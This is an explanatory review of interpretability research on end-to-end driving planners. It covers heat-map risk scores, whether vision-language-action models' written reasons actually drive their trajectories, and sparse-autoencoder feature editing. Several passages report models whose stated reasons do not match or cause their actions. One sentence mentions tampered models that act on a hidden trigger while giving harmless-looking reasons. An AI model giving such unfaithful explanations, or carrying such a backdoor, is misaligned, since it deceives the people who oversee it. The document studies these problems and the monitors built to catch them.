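Engineers can also train a network so that its internal activity is easier to read. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn tried this with TCP, a CARLA planner that uses one front camera. Its image layers produce many feature maps, each a grid of activations, and several can respond to the same part of the image. The researchers added a diversity loss that rewards maps for being active in different places. For the activation $m_{ij}^l$ at position $(i,j)$ in map $l$, with $\bar{f}_l$ as that map's average activation, they calculate

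$$\hat{s}_{ij}^{\,l} = \frac{\exp(m_{ij}^l)}{\sum_{i',j'}\exp(m_{i'j'}^l)} \cdot \frac{\bar{f}_l}{\max_c \bar{f}_c}, \qquad L_{\text{div}} = -\sum_{i,j}\max_l \hat{s}_{ij}^{\,l}$$

The first fraction turns each map into shares that add up to 1, and the second gives less weight to maps with little activity. For example, if two equally active maps with only two positions both have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the larger share at each position is added to give 1.0, so the loss is −1.0. If the second map has shares of 0.1 and 0.9 instead, the sum is 1.8 and the loss falls to −1.8, so training pushes the maps to be active at different positions.

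The change improved driving. On a set of CARLA test routes, TCP's driving score rose from 53.1 to 61.9 out of 100, and red-light violations fell from 0.04 to 0.01 per kilometre. The gain depends on how heavily training weights the new loss, and the researchers chose that weight using the same routes. With four of the six weights they tried, the planner scored below the original. The result on CARLA's secret leaderboard routes is therefore better evidence. The new planner scored 70.7 there, compared with 58.6 for the researchers' own copy of TCP.

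Stop-sign violations on the first set of routes rose from 0.09 to 0.14 per kilometre. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn attribute this to speed. The original planner drove hesitantly, so it more often happened to be slow enough to meet the simulator's requirement for stop signs when it reached a painted stop marking, which is visible from the car only briefly.

The evidence for interpretability is weaker. The researchers made heat maps from the last image layer and compared them with the true positions of pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights. In one town, the maps went from covering 9% of those objects' area to covering 30%, and for pedestrians alone from 7% to 60%. But coverage can rise simply because a map highlights more of the image, and a map that highlighted all of it would cover 100%. About 2% of the highlighted area fell on the objects in both cases, which implies that the highlighted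 area roughly tripled and took in much more of everything else too. In another town, the maps' overlap with the road surface rose from 0.02 to 0.40.

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn argue that better interpretability goes with fewer violations. The same training loss improved both in their tests, but it could have made the features more useful for driving without making the heat maps more faithful. They didn't hide the highlighted regions to see whether the car's actions changed. They compared the amount of highlighting with the steering signal and found correlations of 0.12 and 0.19, each of which accounts for less than 4% of the variation.

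### Finding the regions behind a plan

Yang and colleagues asked whether the shape of a heat map can warn of a bad plan. ThirdEye, an existing system, had used attention maps for this, but Yang and colleagues chose perturbation because attention may not reflect the evidence a planner uses.

Their method divides the images from six cameras into small regions of similar pixels and treats them all as one set, $V$. It then looks for the regions that best account for the trajectory $\hat{y}$. For a group of regions $S$, let $\hat{y}(S)$ be the trajectory when only those regions are visible and $\hat{y}(V \setminus S)$ the trajectory when only those regions are hidden. The method calculates two scores:

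$$F_{\text{suf}}(S) = -\lVert \hat{y}(S) - \hat{y}\rVert_2, \qquad F_{\text{nec}}(S) = \lVert \hat{y}(V \setminus S) - \hat{y}\rVert_2$$

The sufficiency score is close to zero if the regions alone reproduce the plan, and the necessity score is high if the plan changes a lot without them. The method combines the two scores in a weighted sum.

At the zebra crossing, suppose showing only the woman and the road around her moves the planned path by 0.5 metres, and hiding them moves it by 3 metres. With equal weights, the combined score for this region is $-0.5 + 3 = 2.5$. If showing only the sky moves the path by 5 metres and hiding it moves the path by 0.1 metres, the sky scores $-5 + 0.1 = -4.9$.

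Trying every group would take far too long, so the method builds one up by repeatedly adding whichever region raises the score most. Even this is slow, because ranking 60 regions takes $60 + 59 + \dots + 1 = 1{,}830$ comparisons, and each needs two runs of the planner. Yang and colleagues therefore merge neighbouring regions and rank the merged blocks first, then rank the regions inside each block while keeping all the higher-ranked blocks in place. With 12 blocks of five regions, this takes 78 comparisons for the blocks and 15 inside each one, or 258 in total.

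The ranking isn't guaranteed to be the best possible. The usual guarantee for this kind of search requires each region to add less as the group grows, which may not hold for a neural network. For example, a traffic light and the lane it controls might matter only together.

Each region's score is the amount it added to the total. Yang and colleagues tested the resulting rankings by revealing and hiding regions in order. Their method did much better than RISE, which hides random parts of the image, and somewhat worse than EAGLE, a slower search without merged blocks. These tests measure almost the same things as the sufficiency and necessity scores, so they favour methods that search for high scores.

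### Turning the map into a risk score

Yang and colleagues reduce each map to three numbers to compare maps across thousands of scenes. They first rescale the scores so that $p(c,u,v)$, the share of pixel $(u,v)$ in camera $c$, sums to 1 over all six images.

Attribution entropy measures how widely the scores are spread over all the pixels:

$$H = -\sum_{c,u,v} p(c,u,v)\,\log p(c,u,v)$$

It is 0 if one pixel has the whole score and $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ if four pixels share it equally. Spatial variance measures the spread within each camera's image, as the average squared distance of the scores from their centre. The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly the cameras share the total. With $m_c$ as the total for camera $c$ and $C$ as the number of cameras, it is

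$$\mathrm{Gini} = \frac{\sum_c\sum_{c'}|m_c - m_{c'}|}{2C\sum_c m_c}$$

If all six cameras have equal totals, it is 0. If the front camera has half of the combined total and the others have a tenth each, it is $4/12 = 0.33$. If the front camera has all of it, the value is $10/12 = 0.83$.

Yang and colleagues expected plans to be riskier when they depend on a small area or a single camera, because a reflection or an obstruction there could change the plan. This is reasonable, but a safe plan can also depend on a small area. For example, a planner braking for a child in the road ought to depend heavily on one small part of one image.

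They tested the idea on three planners, BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, using the nuScenes validation scenes. One statistical model combined the three numbers to predict the average displacement error (ADE), and another used them to predict whether the planned path would overlap with an object. For comparison, they did the same with three facts about the layout of each scene: how many objects were visible, how widely they were spread and how unevenly they were divided between cameras.

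The table gives the rank correlation with ADE and the AUROC for collisions. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen plan with a collision gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen plan without one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Information used | Measure | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat-map statistics | Correlation with ADE | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Object layout | Correlation with ADE | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
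| Heat-map statistics | AUROC | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Object layout | AUROC | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Both | AUROC | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The heat-map results held up on scenes not used to fit the statistical models, with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.78. When the researchers used RISE to make the maps, the AUROCs fell to between 0.64 and 0.73, so the signal doesn't come only from their own search method. Entropy was the most useful statistic for BridgeAD and UniAD, but spatial variance worked best for GenAD, where entropy had almost no correlation with ADE. An engineer would therefore have to refit the score for each planner, and perhaps after each retraining.

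For UniAD, the car's speed alone correlated more strongly with ADE than the heat-map statistics did (0.40 compared with 0.30). This fits the earlier finding that planners rely on ego status in nuScenes. The statistics can't capture ego status because they come only from camera images. They did add some information, since combining them with speed and nine other facts about the scene raised the correlation to 0.48.

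For the other two planners, the ten facts seemed to predict very little. But for GenAD, speed alone gave an AUROC of 0.65, while all ten facts together gave 0.48. A combined model that does worse than one of its own inputs is a poor baseline, so a better-fitted one might narrow the gap.

### The score as an alarm

The method is not yet fast enough to monitor risk in real time. It took an average of 174 seconds per sample for GenAD, 268 for BridgeAD and 1,270 for UniAD. At UniAD's rate, analysing 1,000 samples one after another would take nearly 15 days. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest faster gradient-based versions for future work.

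Speed is only part of the problem. Suppose the calculation were instant, and an engineer set the alarm to catch 70% of risky scenes and stay silent in 70% of safe ones. Those figures are an illustrative assumption, but they are about what an AUROC of 0.77 allows if the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. Suppose also, again for illustration, that one scene in 100 is risky. Out of 10,000 scenes, 100 are risky and the alarm catches 70 of them. It also goes off in 30% of the 9,900 safe scenes, which is 2,970 times. The share of alarms that are true is

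$$\frac{70}{70 + 2{,}970} \approx 2.3\%$$

About 43 in every 44 alarms would be false. If only one scene in 1,000 were risky, the share of true alarms would fall to about 0.2%. Under the original assumptions, a stricter setting that triggers the alarm in only 3% of safe scenes would catch about 20% of the risky ones, and 94% of its alarms would still be false. If the car braked at every alarm, it would often stop needlessly, which is also what makes an oversensitive safety checker dangerous.

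The study is also open-loop, so the planner could not correct its course before a predicted "collision". A high ADE may only mean that the planner chose a safe path different from the human driver's. Yang and colleagues warn against treating the AUROC as a safety certificate and recommend independent closed-loop testing alongside it.

The score is more plausible as a way to choose scenes for engineers to examine. On held-out scenes, the highest-scoring 10% contained 40% to 42% of the worst tenth of plans by ADE, about four times what random selection would find. For recorded drives, though, engineers can calculate ADE directly from the human path in a fraction of a second. The heat-map score would be worth computing mainly to find possible collisions in footage where nobody has labelled the other road users.

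## Are a driving model's written reasons its real reasons?

A heat map may show that a planner depends on a pedestrian at a zebra crossing, but an engineer still has to work out why. Some driving models also produce text, and one might write "Stop for the pedestrian waiting at the kerb" before it stops. That explanation is faithful only if the pedestrian's presence led the model to stop. If the model stopped because the car was already slowing down, the explanation is plausible but not faithful.

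*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes useful reasons from faithful ones, because generating reasons may improve a model's driving even if the text doesn't reflect how the model chose its action.

### Where the text comes from

The simplest design adds a separate captioner to a planner. The captioner is a language network trained to imitate people's written explanations of what drivers did in recorded driving. BDD-X is a small, early dataset of such explanations.

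Another design trains a model to answer questions about the scene from the same image features that it uses for planning. DriveLM, for example, adds linked questions about perception, prediction and planning to nuScenes scenes. The answers can affect a plan if someone feeds them back into the model as context. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) reports that DriveLM relied on a person to select that context. In other models, such as OmniDrive, the planning layers don't receive the written reasoning.

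Reasoning-first models generate text and then produce a trajectory with that text among their inputs. The arrows below show what can affect what.

| Design | Route to the trajectory | Route to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Separate captioner | Images → planner → trajectory | Planner's features → captioner → text |
| Answers from shared features | Images → shared features → trajectory | Images → shared features → text |
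| Reasoning first | Images → text → trajectory, and also images → trajectory | Images → text |

When a captioner writes the text, or the text and trajectory are computed from shared features, the text does not affect the trajectory. An engineer could change the sentence to "The road is clear" and the car would still stop. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that such text may explain the action after the fact instead of determining it.

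In a reasoning-first model, the text can affect the action, but the direct route from the images remains. Suppose the planned speed in metres per second is

$$v = 8 - 0.5\,t - 7.5\,p$$

where $t$ is 1 if the text mentions a pedestrian and $p$ is 1 if the image features indicate one. With both present, the car stops. Without the text, it plans to creep forward at 0.5 m/s, so the sentence accounts for only a sixteenth of the braking. If the text and the images always agree in the training data, any two weights that add up to 8 fit equally well. Training then gives the model no reason to rely on the text.

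### How Alpamayo-R1 learns to give reasons

In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), Nvidia describes a reasoning-first model in detail. Nvidia's engineers found that the reasons in existing datasets were often vague ("be cautious") or irrelevant ("sunny weather"). Some cited events that happened later in the video, which a model couldn't have known about when it had to act.

Each label therefore centres on a decision. For a reaction to an event, the annotator starts from a moment about half a second before the car changes its behaviour. Using only the two seconds of video before that moment, the annotator lists what could have influenced the driver, such as a pedestrian at the kerb. The annotator then watches the next six seconds, picks at most one decision about speed and one about steering from a fixed list, and writes a short explanation using only the causes already listed. People checked or wrote roughly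 a tenth of the labels, and large models such as GPT-5 produced the rest by a similar procedure. The full dataset has 700,000 video segments.

This procedure keeps future events out of the listed causes, but every label is still an outsider's explanation of why a human driver acted. A model that learns to reproduce these explanations may explain human driving well without reporting what produced its own trajectory.

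Training starts from Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model built for physical tasks, and has three stages:

1. The model learns to output driving as a series of accelerations and curvatures. A second network, the action expert, learns to turn random noise into a smooth trajectory. It receives the language model's internal record of the images, the car's past motion and the written reasoning.
2. The model learns to imitate the labelled reasons and the human trajectories together.
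3. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several outputs for each scene, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely.

The rewards score the written reasoning, its agreement with the trajectory, and the trajectory. A large reasoning model grades the text from 0 to 5 against the label. For agreement, a program converts the trajectory into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and gives 1 if they match the behaviour the text describes and 0 otherwise. The trajectory reward penalises collisions, jerky motion and distance from the human path. Nvidia tested combinations of these rewards on a small, 0.5-billion-parameter version of the model.

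| Training | Reasoning grade | Text–path agreement | ADE | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Plus reasoning reward | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Plus agreement reward | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Plus safety reward | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When Nvidia rewarded only the quality of the reasoning, the text scored higher but matched the trajectory less often. An engineer who read only the text would have thought the model had become better at explaining its driving. Adding a reward for agreement between the text and the trajectory fixed the mismatch and also reduced the displacement error.

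Reasoning also came with better driving. In difficult scenes, the best of six predicted paths was on average 0.87 metres from the human one, compared with 0.99 metres for a model trained on trajectories alone. In 75 simulated scenarios, the rate at which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, a difference well within the margin of error. Generating the text takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds the model needs for each plan.

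These gains are a good argument for training models to write reasons, but they don't show that the model uses the reasons when it drives. Learning to predict the labels could have improved its image features, much as learning to detect objects can. To test whether the model uses the reasons, researchers have to change only the text.

### Changing the text

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They tested AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and its 2026 successor, Alpamayo-1.5. The released version of Alpamayo-R1 they used was trained only by imitation, while Alpamayo-1.5 was also trained with reinforcement learning.

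The researchers kept the images and the car's motion fixed, changed the model's text, and recalculated the trajectory. In some runs they deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length. In others they changed the decision in the text by inserting one from another scene, having a language model rewrite it, or negating it with a fixed template. For example, a model that had written "stop for the pedestrian" would instead receive "the path ahead is clear".

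Any change of wording can disturb a neural network a little, even if the meaning stays the same. The researchers therefore subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. If $a$ is the original trajectory, $a_T$ the one after edit $T$, $a_P$ the one after a paraphrase and $D$ the average distance between two trajectories, the effect of the edit is

$$\Delta_T = D(a_T, a) - D(a_P, a)$$

For example, if "the path ahead is clear" moves the planned path by 0.9 metres and "halt for the person at the kerb" moves it by 0.3 metres, the effect is 0.6 metres. The table gives the average effects in metres, with the effect of blanking all the cameras for comparison.

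| Model and scenes | Delete | Filler | Other scene's decision | Rewritten decision | Negated decision | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, nuScenes | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| ORION, nuScenes | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, Nvidia data | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, Nvidia data | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
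| Alpamayo-1.5, Nvidia data | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION depended more on having some text than on what the text meant. On nuScenes, giving AutoVLA a decision from an unrelated scene moved its path by about one centimetre more than a paraphrase did. ORION's result may be partly due to its planner receiving a learned summary vector instead of the words.

Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the meaning of its written reasons. Changing the decision stated in the text moved the end of the model's six-second path by 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, which could put a car in the wrong lane. Manalu and colleagues say that the two Alpamayo models differ only in their final training, so reinforcement learning may have strengthened the effect of the text. Yet deleting the text changed Alpamayo-1.5's path hardly more than a paraphrase did, so the model reached nearly the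 same plan without its written reasons.

A planner can drive correctly and still respond only slightly to false text. If the text reads "the path ahead is clear" while the cameras show a woman stepping out, the car should stop. Blanking every camera is also such a drastic change that almost any edit to a sentence will have a small effect by comparison. The result is evidence against the text as an explanation of the driving, but it doesn't show that the planner is unsafe.

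*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from a much smaller test. When researchers replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning in a single scene with several rationales that called for conflicting behaviour, its trajectory didn't change. Manalu and colleagues averaged over 349 driving events, so their study is better evidence of what the model usually does. The text may matter only in some scenes.

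Song and colleagues built a dataset of about 50,000 driving examples with written reasoning, then trained versions of the same models with different information removed. Leaving out the reasoning made little difference to planning scores, but leaving out the car's motion and navigation data caused large drops. A model trained with neither images nor reasoning scored as well as the full version or better, just as a network without camera input had matched camera-based planners on nuScenes. These results show that a planner may need little of the text to score well, but they can't show whether a particular model uses its text, because each version was trained separately.

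### Changing the scene

Written reasons should also depend on what the cameras show. If engineers erase the woman from the images, a model should no longer write that it is stopping for her.

In 425 cases across AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models, Manalu and colleagues erased the object that the model had named as its reason, along with the object's shadow and reflections, and then had the model write new reasoning and plan again. The new reasoning never treated the erased object as still present. This is good evidence that the models' written reasons depended on the images and weren't just plausible text.

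But the trajectory didn't always follow the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. After the truck was erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its trajectory stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

Chembu and colleagues asked models how hypothetical changes to a scene would affect the car. Suppose a car is driving through a green light, with a pedestrian waiting by the crossing and another car parked on the right. The light is a reason to proceed, the pedestrian would matter if they stepped out, and the parked car is irrelevant. A model that understands causes well should be able to tell these apart.

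The researchers put 7,285 such questions to 13 models. The best, the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for random guessing. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9% and SimLingo, which drives well in the CARLA simulator, scored 34.0%. Formatting partly explains the scores below chance, because the researchers counted an answer as wrong if their program couldn't read it. SimLingo was also developed for simulated streets, while the questions were about real ones.

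Across the 13 models, there was almost no correlation between accuracy on the questions and trajectory error (−0.1). UniDrive-VLA had the lowest trajectory error, 0.68 metres, but ranked seventh on the questions. A sample of 13 could easily miss a moderate correlation, but an engineer can't assume that a model with good answers also plans well. Even a correct answer may not reflect how the model planned, because a model can learn that red lights make cars stop without using the light in its own plan.

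### What agreement doesn't establish

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each model's path ended on the side named in its unedited text. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 nuScenes scenes (93%), Alpamayo-1.5's in 71 of 155 (46%), and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121 (49%). The Alpamayo results are close to chance, but the test may understate how often those models' paths match their text. Their text often describes a small nudge within a lane, and a car that nudges left on a road bending right will still end up to the right of where it started.

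AutoVLA's text and path nearly always agreed on the direction, yet changing the decision in the text barely moved the path. High agreement therefore doesn't prove that the text caused the action. The text and the path may both follow from something else, such as the driving instruction that the model also receives.

Foutter and colleagues make the same point formally. They divide an output into a scene description $z_1$, a justification $z_2$, a chosen manoeuvre $z_3$ and a trajectory $a$, all based on the observation $o$. Each check $R$ equals 1 if two parts are consistent and 0 if they aren't. An output passes only if it passes every check:

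$$\mathcal{F} = R(o,z_1)\,R(z_1,z_2)\,R(z_2,z_3)\,R(z_3,a)\,R(z_2,a)$$

If the model really computes its action through these steps, each part follows from the one before it, so a perfect judge would find every pair consistent. But a model could also pass all five checks without using the steps. It could write "Pedestrian at the kerb; she may cross; stop" and output a path that stops, while computing that path directly from the car's falling speed. To rule this out, an engineer would have to change one of the written steps and see whether the path changes with it.

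Training can still improve agreement considerably. Foutter and colleagues trained a critic to judge the five checks and used its scores as a reward for training a planner. On about 20,000 driving scenarios from Germany, 61.4% of the planner's outputs passed every check, compared with 43.4% when the reward covered only trajectory accuracy. The displacement error rose slightly, from 4.17 to 4.32 metres. Google's Gemini model both labelled the critic's training data and judged the final outputs, which may favour the new planner. However, in a separate test on 100 outputs, Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check.

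The researchers hoped that more consistent reasoning would help in emergencies. They used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes, then counted the scenes in which the text and the path both responded correctly and for the same reason. Their planner did this in 7.6% of scenes and Alpamayo-1.5 in 4.6%. The researchers call this a 1.6-fold improvement, but it is about five scenes against three, too few to show a reliable difference. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield to a cyclist, then steered without slowing down.

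Rewards that tie reasoning to trajectories may also make models worse at answering causal questions. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 33.7 percentage points lower on Chembu and colleagues' causal questions than Cosmos-Reason-2, the general model they matched it with. They attribute the largest drops of this kind to such rewards. But they had only four matched pairs of models, and the models in each pair may differ in other ways.

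### Using reasons that may not be faithful

Engineers can use a mismatch between the text and the trajectory as a warning even if they don't know whether the text influences the trajectory. If the text reads "stop behind the white van" and the trajectory passes it, at least one of them is wrong. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies how to make this check while the car is driving. This is difficult partly because the text refers to things in the scene, while the trajectory is only a list of positions, so the monitor also has to locate the van. The check would miss an error that appears in both, such as the text "the road is clear" with a trajectory through an undetected pedestrian. The paper also cites research on deliberately tampered models, which can act on a hidden trigger while writing harmless-looking reasons.

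People in the car can check some reasons themselves. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) discusses an experiment in which McAfee researchers put a black sticker on a 35 mph sign. A Tesla read the sign as 85 mph and accelerated. Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest that a message such as "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating" could have alerted a passenger or backup driver in time to intervene.

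The message would help because it gives the value that controlled the car's speed. If a language model had written "accelerating because the road is clear", the sentence might have been true of the scene but would have hidden the fault. Atakishiyev and colleagues also propose keeping a log of actions and explanations for crashes without witnesses, and warn that large models can give explanations that sound authoritative but are incorrect. Investigators who relied on such a log could look for the wrong fault.

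## Can a planner's internal features be read and edited?

A driving model computes its trajectory from its internal activations, whatever reasons it outputs as text. If engineers knew which activations represent a pedestrian at a crossing, they could check whether the network had encoded that pedestrian. They could then trace this information to the planned path, and perhaps correct the network if it gave the pedestrian too little weight. Researchers call this kind of work mechanistic interpretability.

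### From neurons to features

A neuron, or single unit of the network, is often hard to interpret on its own because it responds to several unrelated things rather than just one, such as a pedestrian. The usual explanation is that a network learns more features than it has neurons, so it stores each feature as a pattern across several neurons, and the patterns overlap.

Suppose a layer has two neurons but has learned three features. A pedestrian produces the pattern (1, 0), a red light (0, 1) and a car ahead (0.6, 0.8). If the first neuron has a value of 1.2, an engineer can't tell from that neuron alone whether the network has encoded a pedestrian or a car.

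A sparse autoencoder is a second, much smaller network that rewrites the activations as a few active features. Engineers train it on the planner's activations while the planner itself stays frozen. For activations $x$, it computes the feature values $z$ and then uses them to rebuild the activations as $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x)\bigr), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

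TopK sets all but the $k$ largest values to zero, and ReLU does the same to any negative values that remain. Training adjusts the two matrices to reduce the reconstruction error, $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$.

In the example, suppose $k = 1$ and the rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ are the three patterns. If the two neurons have values 1.2 and 1.6, the pedestrian feature gets 1.2, the red light gets 1.6, and the car gets $0.6 \times 1.2 + 0.8 \times 1.6 = 2.0$. Only the largest value is kept, so $z = (0, 0, 2)$. Multiplying the car's pattern by 2 recovers (1.2, 1.6) exactly.

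The same two values could also come from a pedestrian of strength 1.2 and a red light of strength 1.6. The sparse autoencoder outputs "car ahead" because that description needs only one feature. Sparse autoencoders used in practice keep dozens of features active, but they are still built on the assumption that a few features are enough to describe any scene. When that assumption is false, the result can be wrong.

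Training also doesn't name the features, so a person has to form a hypothesis about what each one represents. Some evidence suggests that features are easier to name than neurons. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) used a benchmark based on a large user study and found that the units of a sparse autoencoder were significantly more specific to one thing than neurons were. But a feature can have a clear meaning even if the planner doesn't use it.

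### Naming a planner's features

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) applied the method to two planners, GTRS and iPad, that score candidate trajectories and select the best. GTRS has a separate output, called a head, for each part of the extended NAVSIM score, such as collisions, progress and traffic lights. iPad focuses on the overall score. The researchers attached the sparse autoencoder to the layer just before the scoring, which has one vector for each candidate.

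They named features by looking for what the scenes that most activated each one had in common. They also grouped features that tended to be active together. One group corresponded to intersections and lane markings, another to following other vehicles, and another to straight roads. Several features were active when a car was in front, but differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour.

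For further evidence, they traced each feature back to the camera image as a heat map. They warn that these maps can mislead, because a feature may represent the lighting or weather, which has no specific location in the image, or may depend on the car's speed instead of the cameras. In GTRS, the design of the image layers also tends to produce bright spots in the centre of the map, regardless of what the feature represents.

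A feature can be strongly active and still count against the chosen trajectory. In one scene, a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was among the most active, but it lowered the score of the chosen trajectory, which went straight. An engineer who looked only at activity might have concluded that the markings were a reason for choosing that trajectory.

Motzkus and Bernhard don't expect to name every feature. They call a complete dictionary generally infeasible.

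### From features to the score

To find out which features affect which heads, the researchers used circuit analysis, which looks for a small set of connections that accounts for part of a network's behaviour. They started with a quick estimate for every feature. If $f_h$ is the output of head $h$, $z_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $\bar{z}_i$ is its average over the dataset, the estimated influence in one scene is

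$$\alpha_{h,i} = \frac{\partial f_h}{\partial z_i}\,(z_i - \bar{z}_i)$$

Suppose a "car ahead" feature has a value of 3 in a scene and averages 1, and the traffic-light score rises by 0.02 for each unit of the feature. The feature's estimated contribution to the score is $0.02 \times (3 - 1) = 0.04$.

This is only an approximation, because the slope may change along the way. For the strongest candidates, the researchers therefore set the feature to its average value, ran the heads again and measured the actual change:

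$$I_{h,i} = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\,\bigl|f_h(z) - f_h(z^{(i \leftarrow \bar{z}_i)})\bigr|\,\right]$$

If the traffic-light score falls from 0.95 to 0.92, the effect in that scene is 0.03. A connection stays in the circuit if its average effect exceeds a set fraction of the largest effect on the same head.

When the researchers did this for the "car ahead" features in GTRS, they found connections to every head, including the traffic-light head. They attribute the traffic-light connection to a correlation in the data, since a car close in front often means a junction or a queue at a light. If so, GTRS has partly learned to judge whether a path obeys the lights by whether there is a car in front. This would be causal confusion that engineers can see inside the network. It could matter when the ego vehicle is first in the queue, or when the car in front runs the light.

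The circuit alone doesn't show that this would happen. Because the cut-off is relative, a head can keep a connection even if all the effects on it are tiny. GTRS also chooses between trajectories, so a feature that raises every candidate's traffic-light score by 0.03 doesn't change which one it chooses. A direct test would erase the leading car from images of red lights and check whether the planner then chooses a trajectory that runs the light.

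More reassuringly, when the researchers repeated the analysis on candidate paths likely to hit the car in front, the "car ahead" features had much more influence on the two collision-related heads.

Motzkus and Bernhard also found that the penalty heads are awkward to interpret. The traffic-light head gives its highest score when the scene has no traffic light, so a high score reflects a lack of evidence for a violation. Attribution methods work best when a high output results from something present in the image. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that future planners predict violations directly and reverse the sign afterwards.

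### The camera that made no difference

The researchers removed iPad's inputs one at a time and checked which features changed. Removing the rear camera changed none of them, and the researchers found no measurable gradient from the planner's output to that camera.

A driver changing lanes needs to know whether a faster car is coming up behind. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that training on NAVSIM data may do little to make planners learn this. That would fit NAVSIM's scoring, which doesn't count some collisions from behind as the ego vehicle's fault. They recommend either leaving out the rear camera or changing the training so that the planner has to use it.

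An engineer could have found the same fault by blanking the rear camera and comparing the trajectories. The sparse autoencoder adds the detail that the input has no effect on the features either, but the evidence comes from altering the input.

### Switching off three features

Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to improve GTRS by setting three features to zero in every scene. They chose feature 177 because it had a negative influence on several heads, and features 59 and 71 because they correlated closely with 177 and also influenced several heads. The table compares the planner before and after the edit, with the sparse autoencoder inserted in both cases.

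| NAVSIM measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Extended score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Stays on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Drives in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Obeys traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The edited planner also outscored the original GTRS, which has no sparse autoencoder and scored 0.524. Its plan stayed on the road in about 13 more scenes out of every 100, but it made about a sixth less progress. Motzkus and Bernhard describe the new behaviour as more conservative, with the planner choosing moderate paths in the current lane over risky ones that covered more ground.

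This is a large gain for an edit that took no retraining. But GTRS's score also changes a lot when no features are edited. A sparse autoencoder never rebuilds the activations perfectly, so inserting one changes the planner slightly. The researchers trained 12 autoencoders, including some of a nested type called Matryoshka. The table shows five of them, with no features switched off.

| Version | Features | Active at once | Variance preserved | Extended score |
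|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sparse autoencoder | – | – | – | 0.524 |
| TopK | 128 | 32 | 98.1% | 0.418 |
| TopK, used for the edit | 256 | 64 | 99.5% | 0.497 |
| TopK | 1,024 | 128 | 99.2% | 0.552 |
| Matryoshka | 64 | 16 | 1.3% | 0.080 |
| Matryoshka | 1,024 | 128 | 99.6% | 0.524 |

The score of 0.080 is unsurprising because that version failed to rebuild the activations. But even among the eight versions that preserved at least 98% of the variance, scores ranged from 0.418 to 0.552. One of them beat the original planner by 0.028 from reconstruction error alone. The edited planner's lead of 0.069 over the original is larger, but not by much.

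The researchers do not report two controls that would help separate the effect of these three features from the effect of disturbing the planner: switching off three other equally active features, and making GTRS favour slightly shorter paths in every scene. If either had produced a similar gain, finding feature 177 would have been unnecessary. They also scored the edit on NAVSIM's evaluation scenes without stating that they had chosen the features on different ones. If they used the same scenes for both, the result would partly reflect the choice of features that suited those scenes.

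Motzkus and Bernhard selected the three edited features by their influence on the heads and don't name a concept for any of them. An engineer therefore knows that GTRS scores better without feature 177, but not what the planner no longer takes into account.

### Recovering the route command

Gagvani and colleagues studied their own small single-camera planner, in which all the information for a plan passes through the query, a vector of 384 numbers. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the query after each of the four transformer blocks. Each autoencoder has 384 features, of which 24 can be active at once.

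They then looked for groups among the features of the last block. They kept the 258 features that were active in 0.5% to 50% of scenes, and linked any two that tended to be active in the same scenes (a correlation of at least 0.35). This produced four groups of 27 to 64 features. One was most active on left turns and one on right turns. The other two were associated with driving straight, one at low speed or standing still and the other at high speed. A different grouping method put 94.3% of the features in the same groups.

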